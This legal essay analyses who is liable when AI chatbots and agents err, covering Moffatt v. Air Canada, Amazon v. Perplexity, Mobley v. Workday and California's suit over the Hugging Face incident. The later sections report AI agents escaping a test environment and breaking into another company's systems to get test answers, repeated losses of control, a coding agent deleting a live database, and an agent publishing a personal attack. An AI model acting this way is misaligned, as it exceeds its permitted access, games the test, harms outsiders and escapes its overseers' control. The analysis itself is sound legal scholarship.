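The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduced rate within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

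Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been no stronger if a human employee had given the information. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site less reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

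Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the case to fellow private law scholars as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, which seems fair. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, but the airline had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A company that could prove careful testing might win on the same facts, because the claim was for negligence. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been much simpler than today's.

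A US passenger would also have to contend with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which preempts state laws relating to an airline's prices, routes or services. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the Act bars suits against airlines under state consumer protection law, but not suits over promises that the airline itself made. An American in Moffatt's position would therefore do better to argue that the chatbot's answer was a contractual promise. Under that argument, it also would not matter whether the airline had taken care.

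Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has issued guidance for businesses that use AI agents. Like the tribunal's decision, the guidance starts from the position that a business is responsible for what its AI agent tells customers, much as it is responsible for its staff. The guidance does not bind courts, but the CMA has stronger enforcement powers than the FTC. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, even for a first offence.

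### Contracts that no person reads

US law has long accepted that software can form a contract. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. UETA calls a program an "electronic agent" if it starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Despite the name, an electronic agent is a tool and not a legal agent. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody on either side knew about it or read its terms. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn and write their own instructions, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

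UETA also covers mistakes people make when dealing with automated systems. Someone who types 10 instead of 1 when ordering from an automated shop can undo the order if the shop's software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can protect itself with a confirmation screen that gives buyers a chance to correct errors.

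The rule is poorly suited to AI agents because it covers only an error that an *individual* made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If a person asks their own AI agent for one item and it orders ten, the individual made no error, at least on a literal reading. The rule also does not cover an error by the seller's software. The ordinary law of mistake applies in both situations.

Under that law, a party can usually escape a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake concerned something basic and the party did not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In 2001 California's supreme court let a car dealer out of a sale after a newspaper advertised a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. A shop whose AI agent accidentally offers a large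 discount could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker if the shop had known for months that the agent invented discounts, because a court could then find that the shop had accepted the risk.

In July 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. However, the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This is a sensible compromise, but the test of what the user could reasonably have expected is hard to apply to open-ended systems. A business knows that its AI agent will sometimes get prices wrong, without knowing which ones. If that general knowledge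 counts as expecting the error, the rule will rarely protect users.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The law of mistake often depends on what the other party knew, and a program knows nothing in the relevant sense. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where the trading firm B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped one of its programs from supplying prices. The exchange's software then bought ether from B2C2 for two customers at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

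Quoine argued that the trades were void because of an obvious mistake. B2C2's programmer had included the price of 10 as a fallback for when the market supplied too little data. By a majority of four to one, the court looked at what the programmer had known from writing the program until the trades took place. He had not known or expected that anyone would accept that price only by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for breaking them. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, preferred to ask what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

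The majority's approach suited B2C2's program, which always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer's intentions were a good guide to its behaviour. The approach is harder to apply to an AI agent that haggles, because nobody at the shop or the AI developer chooses the price it reaches. A court could look instead at what the deployer knew about how the agent usually behaves, but this would often reveal little about a single bargain. Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not require anyone to have thought about the price beforehand.

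### AI agents that shop for a user

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to spend up to $200 on a coffee machine, and it buys one for $900. A human assistant would have had no actual authority to spend that much, but might have had apparent authority. Software can't hold either kind, but the same reasoning is useful. The shop received an order from the customer's logged-in account, with a stored card, and didn't know about the limit. The customer will probably have to pay unless the shop allows returns.

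The result should change if the shop had reason to suspect a mistake, for example because 40 coffee machines were to be delivered to a small flat. It should also change if hidden text on the shop's page tricked the AI agent into choosing the more expensive machine, since the shop would then have caused the mistake.

Card protections may not help the customer. Federal law normally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but defines unauthorised use as use by another *person* without actual, implied or apparent authority. An AI agent is not a person, and the customer gave it the card. The customer could try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, based on the company's contract, advertising or carelessness, though its terms will probably limit its liability.

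A shop that knows it is dealing with an AI agent has more reason to check a strange order. It may also prefer to turn the agent away, as Amazon wants to do.

### When the website refuses

Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet web browser, which has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity did not have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal hacking statute and a similar California law.

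Amazon had a helpful precedent from 2016, about a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform can revoke an outsider's access even if users have willingly shared their login details. In March 2026 a trial judge, Maxine Chesney, reasoned similarly and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts. The appeals court put her order on hold almost at once.

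The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), decided on August 4, cancelled the order. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first such court to consider how the hacking statute applies to AI agents. The court reasoned in three steps:

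1. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, which means a person. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
2. Access means entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers exchanged messages with the user's computer and never contacted Amazon's directly, so the user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help.
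3. The statute is mainly a criminal one, so courts read any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might also have made criminals of ordinary users who had helped Perplexity get in.

At the June hearing, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. The court's analogy seems right for a browser on the user's own machine. It is less obviously right for an AI agent that runs entirely on its supplier's servers and signs in from there, because then the supplier's computers contact the website. The court left that case open by limiting its ruling to the facts before it.

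The court did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal, because it had already found that Perplexity had probably not entered Amazon's computers. It decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, which was enough to cancel a temporary order. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and it noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

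Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the accusation concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon, it could undermine the second step of the ruling.

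Over the same weekend Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents breach the conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon compares AI shopping services to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Contract law helps Amazon less than hacking law does. The customer accepted Amazon's conditions and so is the obvious party to sue for breaking them, but few shops want to sue their customers. Amazon can close accounts or try to show that Perplexity also accepted the conditions. It could also argue that Perplexity wrongfully induced customers to break their contracts, which is a separate tort.

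### A supplier as the employers' legal agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff argues that a software supplier is a legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

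Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. He filed again, alleging that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. In July 2024 Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on that theory but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

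Lin reasoned that Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying each employer's criteria mechanically. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that she added that an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut discrimination law. Her theory is consistent with the Restatement because the alleged legal agent is Workday, a company, and the software is the tool it uses to do the work.

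*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends the theory at length. Congress did not define "agent", so Chang argues that courts should give the word its common law meaning. Under that meaning, the employer must agree that Workday will act for it, Workday must agree or do the work, and the employer must have a right of control. Control is difficult to establish because employers cannot see how the software ranks people. Chang argues that employers keep enough control because they can change the settings, audit the results, override a rejection or cancel the contract.

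The power to cancel a contract is weak evidence that a supplier is the customer's legal agent, because every customer has that power. The power to change settings and override rejections is better evidence, because the Restatement treats the right to give instructions during the work as part of a principal's control. Chang would also exclude suppliers of mere tools, such as a database that stores applications without scoring them. It will be hard to decide whether a product that only sorts applicants by a criterion the employer chose is a mere tool.

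Workday relied mainly on a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these statutes, even though they act for the employer. Lin distinguished that case because the court there was worried about ruinous suits against people with modest means, which is not a concern with a large software company.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 the company argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed. Lin maintained that it does. In March Workday asked permission to appeal early, and Mobley filed a third amended complaint. No court has decided whether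 the software discriminated against anyone, or whether Workday was the employers' legal agent.

*Mobley* and the Perplexity ruling seem inconsistent, since *Mobley* treats a supplier as acting through its software and the Perplexity ruling treats the software as the user's tool. The statutes explain much of the difference. Discrimination law names "any agent" and is mostly civil, while the hacking statute requires a person's intentional entry and violations can lead to prison. The customers also gave up different amounts of choice. An Amazon shopper decides what to buy, while an employer may never see the applicants that Workday's software rejects. Whether a supplier is responsible for an AI agent's act may therefore vary from one law to the next, even within the same court.

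### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, propose a more general approach in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They point out that much of the law makes liability depend on intent, so if an AI system has no intentions, a business could escape such liability by replacing an employee with software. They would prevent this by using objective standards. A court could presume that the software intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, ask whether its conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or impose strict liability. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the software would be responsible.

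A central principle proposed for AI agents is that nobody should owe less care because they used one instead of a person. This works well for contracts and negligence, where courts already judge people by their outward conduct rather than their state of mind. It would also close the gap in tort law created by treating software as a tool, because a business would be liable for conduct by its AI agent that would have been careless in an employee.

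The proposal is harder to apply to crimes and other wrongs that require intent. At the Perplexity hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court avoided the question. Its rule of reading criminal statutes narrowly is a good reason for judges not to presume intent where Congress requires it, so a legislature would probably have to create that presumption. Presuming that software intends every foreseeable consequence could also be too broad for an open-ended system.

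Judging reasonable care also requires something to compare the AI agent with. An agent that books one wrong flight in 500 might be the best on the market, but a human clerk with the same record might be careless. Ayres and Balkin's principle suggests comparing the agent with the clerk, at least where the software replaced one.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves, without making them legal persons, and that developers should design these agents to refuse illegal instructions. They worry that making humans pay afterwards will not deter enough lawbreaking. Their approach could prevent some harm, but a human or a company would still need to pay when the design fails.

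### The wrong ticket

A customer asked a travel firm for a flight to Portland, Oregon, and the firm's AI agent bought one to Portland, Maine. The firm is the customer's legal agent for the booking, and the AI agent is the firm's tool. The customer authorised only a flight to Oregon. The airline might still argue that it reasonably believed the firm had authority to buy the ticket, since travel firms routinely book for passengers and a ticket to Maine is not unusual. The customer may therefore be unable to get the money back from the airline.

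The customer has a much better claim against the firm, because it did not follow a clear instruction. Suppose both tickets cost $400 and a replacement ticket to Oregon now costs $550. The firm should refund the $400 and pay the extra $150, so that the customer reaches Oregon for the agreed price. It makes no difference that nobody at the firm chose Maine, or that the AI agent usually gets bookings right. The firm can try to recover its loss from the developer, but whether it succeeds depends on the licence's terms on errors.

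The outcome is less clear if the customer typed only "Portland", because the mistake is then partly the customer's own. UETA may allow the customer to undo the booking with the firm if the AI agent gave no chance to correct the mistake. A confirmation page that clearly showed "Portland, Maine" would remove that protection and give the firm a reasonable defence to a negligence claim. Either way, contract law does not compensate losses that the customer could easily have avoided by reporting the error quickly.

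A Ninth Circuit ruling on Workday's status would do the most to settle when a supplier becomes a legal agent. Amazon's amended complaint may show whether a website can use its terms to keep out AI agents that its customers have invited. For mistaken purchases, there is still no appeal decision on whether the law of mistake protects a user who disowns an order that their AI agent placed.

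## Harm that nobody told the AI agent to do

An AI agent sometimes harms a third party by doing something that no user, deployer or developer asked for. Existing law can make a company pay, but the injured person will usually have to show that the company was careless in how it tested, released or supervised the software. Other doctrines would remove the need to prove carelessness, but courts would have to extend each of them to cover AI. No court has yet decided such a case, so the only guidance comes from pending complaints, a federal investigation and precedents that don't involve AI.

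### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models, AI agents running on those models left their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the California complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The intrusion reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models, datasets or applications.

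Nobody has alleged that anyone at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. This is still an easier case than the travel firm's break-in, because one company built the models, set the task and ran the test. If the law cannot attribute this intrusion to anyone, it is unlikely to attribute one in which a customer, a deployer and a developer each made some of the decisions.

Hugging Face also had no part in OpenAI's test. By contrast, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had chosen the tool that harmed it and given it access to its systems. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that in April a coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database, without being asked. Any claim by PocketOS against the suppliers would depend heavily on their contract terms. An outsider has no contract with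 the suppliers and has to rely on tort law or a regulator.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the BBC called it apparently the first suit by a state over the attack, although Iowa had sued a month earlier over OpenAI's testing of AI agents. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law group had also sued.

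The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The attorney general does not have to show that the state itself lost money to bring either claim, which avoids a difficulty a private plaintiff would face.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Its argument rests on what OpenAI allegedly knew and did beforehand:

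- OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments that it includes in the models it releases.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that AI agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

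On these facts, the state seems to have a strong case that the harm was foreseeable. Courts usually ask only whether a company should have expected the general kind of harm, and the most obvious danger of testing how well a model can hack is that it will hack something outside the test.

California also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. How damning that gap is depends largely on what each incident involved, since an AI agent briefly opening a forbidden web page is not comparable to what happened at Hugging Face. Some of the others were plainly serious, including, by the state's account, intrusions into foreign government databases of health information and an incident in which AI agents gained administrator-level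 access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The incidents before July matter most for foreseeability, because only those could have warned the company.

In the deception part of the case, the state says OpenAI publicly promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but did not follow its own policies. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports that one of those policies, the Preparedness Framework, called for continuous monitoring. A court can check such a promise against records much more easily than it can decide whether a chatbot is "safe". The 53 or more undisclosed incidents support the deception claim if OpenAI's public statements implied that it had reported every incident or that its tests were under control.

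*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying AI agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The first point is a poor defence against liability, because a danger that the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. It is a stronger argument against the court-ordered changes, because an order that restricts one developer does little for the public if its competitors run the same tests.

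### What counts as one violation

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The profits may be hard to identify, since a failed internal test brings in no revenue. The state would have to trace revenue to products that came out of unsafe testing or to customers attracted by the safety promises.

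As in Florida's suit, the total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

| If one violation is | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| An AI agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| A single hostile action in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million |
| A user whom OpenAI misled | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

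The first three rows use the state's own figures, and the last is an illustration. With two defendants, every total could double. The statute does not define a violation, so California courts decide what counts as one based on the facts. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications and charged $1,250 for each.

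That precedent suggests that the large penalties would come from the deception claim, not from the attack itself. But the mesh marketing went to doctors and patients who were choosing a treatment, while few ChatGPT users can have read, and been misled by, what OpenAI wrote about the security of its research environment. The state would need evidence of how many people the statements reached. If the court counts only the 80 incidents, the penalty will be too small to matter to a company of OpenAI's size, and only the order to change its practices will have a real effect.

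### Iowa and the FTC

All eight states that sued OpenAI in October cite its admissions about Hugging Face, but Bernard and Hendrix note that only Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of AI agents. Iowa's consumer fraud statute covers practices connected with selling or advertising goods and services. If the count relies on that statute, Iowa will have to link a laboratory test to something OpenAI sells. California's law is broader because it covers any business practice.

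The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites reports that the agency was examining possible unfair or deceptive acts and planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On October 14 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena does not establish whether anyone broke the law.

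Ferguson stated the FTC's position on AI agents at a Reuters event on September 25. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson complained that describing AI agents as if they were people helps shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. Ferguson wants to use product liability and consumer protection law first and consider new powers only if those are not enough. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". These were one official's remarks, which carry less legal weight than even a proposed policy statement.

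The FTC could defend the position without Ferguson's comparison between an AI agent and a tool that does what someone tells it, because neither deception nor unfairness requires intent. The agency could define the unfair practice as failing to adequately contain models that are good at hacking while testing them, much as it did with Rite Aid's use of facial recognition. It would still have to show likely injury to consumers, which could be difficult because Hugging Face is a business. The five customer datasets might help show that injury if they contained ordinary people's information. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that autumn, since breaking a public promise can be deceptive.

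Any order would also need to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to "test AI agents safely" would have the same flaw. An order that required named controls, outside inspection and a report within a day of any escape would probably be upheld.

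### Why hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may be the least useful law against a break-in by an AI agent, although it is the obvious one to use. The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling treats an AI agent as a tool, so a plaintiff would have to show that a person at OpenAI intended the access. The law professor Paul Ohm agrees that AI agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but liability under the statute depends on a person's state of mind.

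Perplexity intended its Assistant to use Amazon's website but probably had not accessed Amazon's computers itself. The access at Hugging Face is easier to treat as OpenAI's, because the AI agents came out of OpenAI's own research environment, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it.

A plaintiff might answer that in tort law a person intends a result if they are practically certain it will follow. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and each has a 1% chance of an escape. The chance of at least one escape is over 99.99%, so the developer can be almost sure that an escape will damage some system. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law limits this kind of argument to cases where the defendant was practically certain of harming a particular person or someone in a small, localised group. Otherwise the law would treat every carmaker as intending the deaths it can predict from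 accident statistics. A criminal court would be even less willing to accept the argument.

Courts could presume intent from foreseeable consequences, as Ayres and Balkin suggest, but the intent requirement in hacking law usefully protects people who open someone else's files by mistake. Congress could instead punish *recklessly* releasing software that breaks into computers, which would fit the alleged conduct at OpenAI much better than intent does. Until it does so, the company's responsibility has to rest on another legal basis.

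### Careless supervision

In a negligence claim, the court would ask what OpenAI's staff did and would not need to treat the intrusion as the company's own act. The law already treats parents of young children this way. Parents in California are not automatically liable for a child's violence, but in 1953 an appeals court let a babysitter sue the parents of a four-year-old for their own failure to warn her that he habitually attacked people. A developer that knows its AI agents tend to get out of their test environments is in a similar position, and the 80 incidents the state alleges would be useful evidence of that tendency.

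The plaintiff would not need to show a special relationship either, since the claim would concern a danger that OpenAI created. The obvious precautions are a better barrier between the test and the internet, someone watching the alerts, and a way to stop every AI agent at once. OpenAI has since said that it is making its test environments more isolated, tightening internet access and adding monitoring, which suggests that such measures were feasible. California courts would generally not let a plaintiff use later improvements to prove negligence, but the plaintiff could have an expert testify that the measures were feasible.

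The main obstacle is that courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence to people who lose only money. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak forced residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured the businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face probably spent money on investigators and repairs, so it would have to argue either that an intruder who alters or copies data damages property, or that a company whose systems an intruder has entered is a direct victim, unlike a shop that loses passing trade. The second argument seems right, but no appellate court has accepted it for an AI agent.

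This route also fails if AI agents escape despite the best available barriers and constant monitoring.

### An employer's liability

The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' torts does not cover software, so a court would have to extend it by analogy. If a court did, the Hugging Face intrusion would probably fall within the scope of the agent's work.

To decide whether an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, California courts ask whether the wrong grew out of the job. In 1946 the state's supreme court held a builder liable after its carpenter threw a hammer at another workman during an argument about the work. In 1995 the same court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a technician's sexual assault of a patient, because his duties gave him the opportunity but had no other connection to the assault. AI agents that break into a system to get the answers to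 a test their developer set them seem much closer to the carpenter than to the technician.

The analogy between an AI agent and an employee has a weakness. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and it is unclear what tort software can commit when it has no duties and no state of mind. A court would have to ask whether a human doing the same thing would have been liable. That test would work for the Hugging Face incident, because a human tester who did the same thing would have been at least a trespasser.

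The second weakness is that the rule would have no natural limit. Employees have private lives, and the scope of employment keeps an employer from paying for their private quarrels. Everything an AI agent does, by contrast, comes from its task, its training or a malfunction, and a court could attribute all three to the company. Extending the rule would therefore make companies liable for nearly everything their AI agents do that would be wrongful in a person. That may be a good policy, but it is a bigger change than the word "analogy" implies.

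### Abnormally dangerous activities

Porcaro's proposal to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous would also remove the need to prove carelessness. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. California's supreme court applied similar reasoning in 1948 to a firm that fumigated a building with cyanide gas, which seeped into a shop and injured an employee.

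Training and testing the most advanced models is uncommon, since only a handful of companies do it. The condition about reasonable care is harder to meet, because California argues that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with proper barriers and oversight. If that is true, negligence law deals with the risk adequately. A federal appeals court reasoned the same way in 1990, after thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. It refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because a carefully maintained car would not have leaked.

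A victim therefore has to choose which argument to stress. Evidence that OpenAI was careless helps a negligence claim but weakens this one. OpenAI's statement that every major lab faces the same challenge does the opposite, because it suggests that care alone may not remove the danger.

The doctrine also requires physical harm, which rules out most of the Hugging Face losses. It is a poor fit for a stolen dataset, but it would suit a case in which an AI agent disabled a hospital or a power station despite excellent precautions.

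### Public nuisance

Of the four routes, only public nuisance is mainly about stopping a danger before it causes more harm. A standard example is storing explosives in the middle of a city, where a court can order the owner to remove them before they explode. California similarly argues that OpenAI's tests endanger any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has also asked a court to abate a public nuisance, which it says is ChatGPT itself.

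The state has to identify a right that the whole community shares. Hugging Face's right to keep intruders out of its servers is private, and 80 private wrongs do not automatically add up to a public one. California's best answer is that the threat is general, because nobody can know whose system an escaped AI agent will enter next. The comparison with explosives is imperfect, though, because neighbours can see which houses an explosion would destroy, whereas the state would need evidence of how often AI agents escape and how much damage they are likely to do.

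Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was poisonous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, reasoning that public nuisance law does not cover the marketing of a lawful product. OpenAI's tests fit the tort more easily than either example in one respect, because the company still controlled the dangerous thing when the harm occurred, whereas the paint and pills had long since passed to other people.

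If the state wins, the judge will have to design the remedy. California alleges, according to Headwaters Wire, that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1. A pause is evidently possible, but one of six days is little guide to the cost of a long one. An order requiring barriers, monitoring and prompt disclosure would fit the proven danger better than an order to stop developing models, and an appeals court would be more likely to uphold it.

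### Sorting harms by what the user authorised

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers a different way to decide who should pay. It adapts the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which treats plans as commitments that coordinate what people do over time. Yao proposes that courts use the record of what the human and the software did to find the step at which the software departed from the plan the human had authorised. The kind of departure would then determine which existing doctrine applies.

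| Relation between the human and the harmful step | Doctrine | Who would usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| The human controlled every step | Ordinary product liability | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The human set the goal and the software chose the means | The rules on independent contractors | The developer or deployer, if it failed to limit risky means |
| The software gave advice and the human acted on it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The human, unless the software concealed its uncertainty |
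| The software pursued a goal that the human never approved | The rule that an employer does not pay for an employee's private "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so the case belongs in the second row. Yao would ask why the system let the agent make such a commitment without the man's approval.

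Another example is closer to a harm that nobody requested. In February 2026 the programmer Scott Shambaugh reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution to a software project. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write blog posts, and had not read the attack before it appeared. Yao divides the episode into three stages: the operator's original instructions were lawful, writing the attack served a goal the operator had never set, and publishing it was a consequential step that should have required confirmation.

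On this view, the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the AI agent and whether they ignored warnings. The developer could be mainly liable if its system allowed such posts without review. Shifting liability to the developer in this way seems too generous to the operator, who turned on the blogging and chose not to check the results. The operator used an OpenClaw-style system, which people install and run themselves, so its developer could not have seen or stopped the post.

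Yao's proposed standard of care is more useful than the sorting. Under it, the system should describe any step that is irreversible, costly, legally significant or likely to affect outsiders, and wait for approval before taking it. Yao admits that users may start approving everything out of habit. Even so, a court could check whether a product had this control much more easily than it could judge whether a model's output was reasonable.

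The framework does not fit the Hugging Face break-in well. The break-in was a means to the goal that OpenAI had set, so it belongs in the second row. But a business that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's methods, and the contractor pays instead. Software can't pay, so Yao moves the liability to the company that gave it dangerous capabilities and too few limits. That is in substance a negligence claim against the developer, and the contractor rules add little to it. The fourth row would not help either, because strict product liability applies to products that a company has supplied to others, and these models were still experimental. A request for approval would also have been useless if it depended on the cooperation of software that was getting around its controls, so the barrier has to be one that the AI agent cannot switch off.

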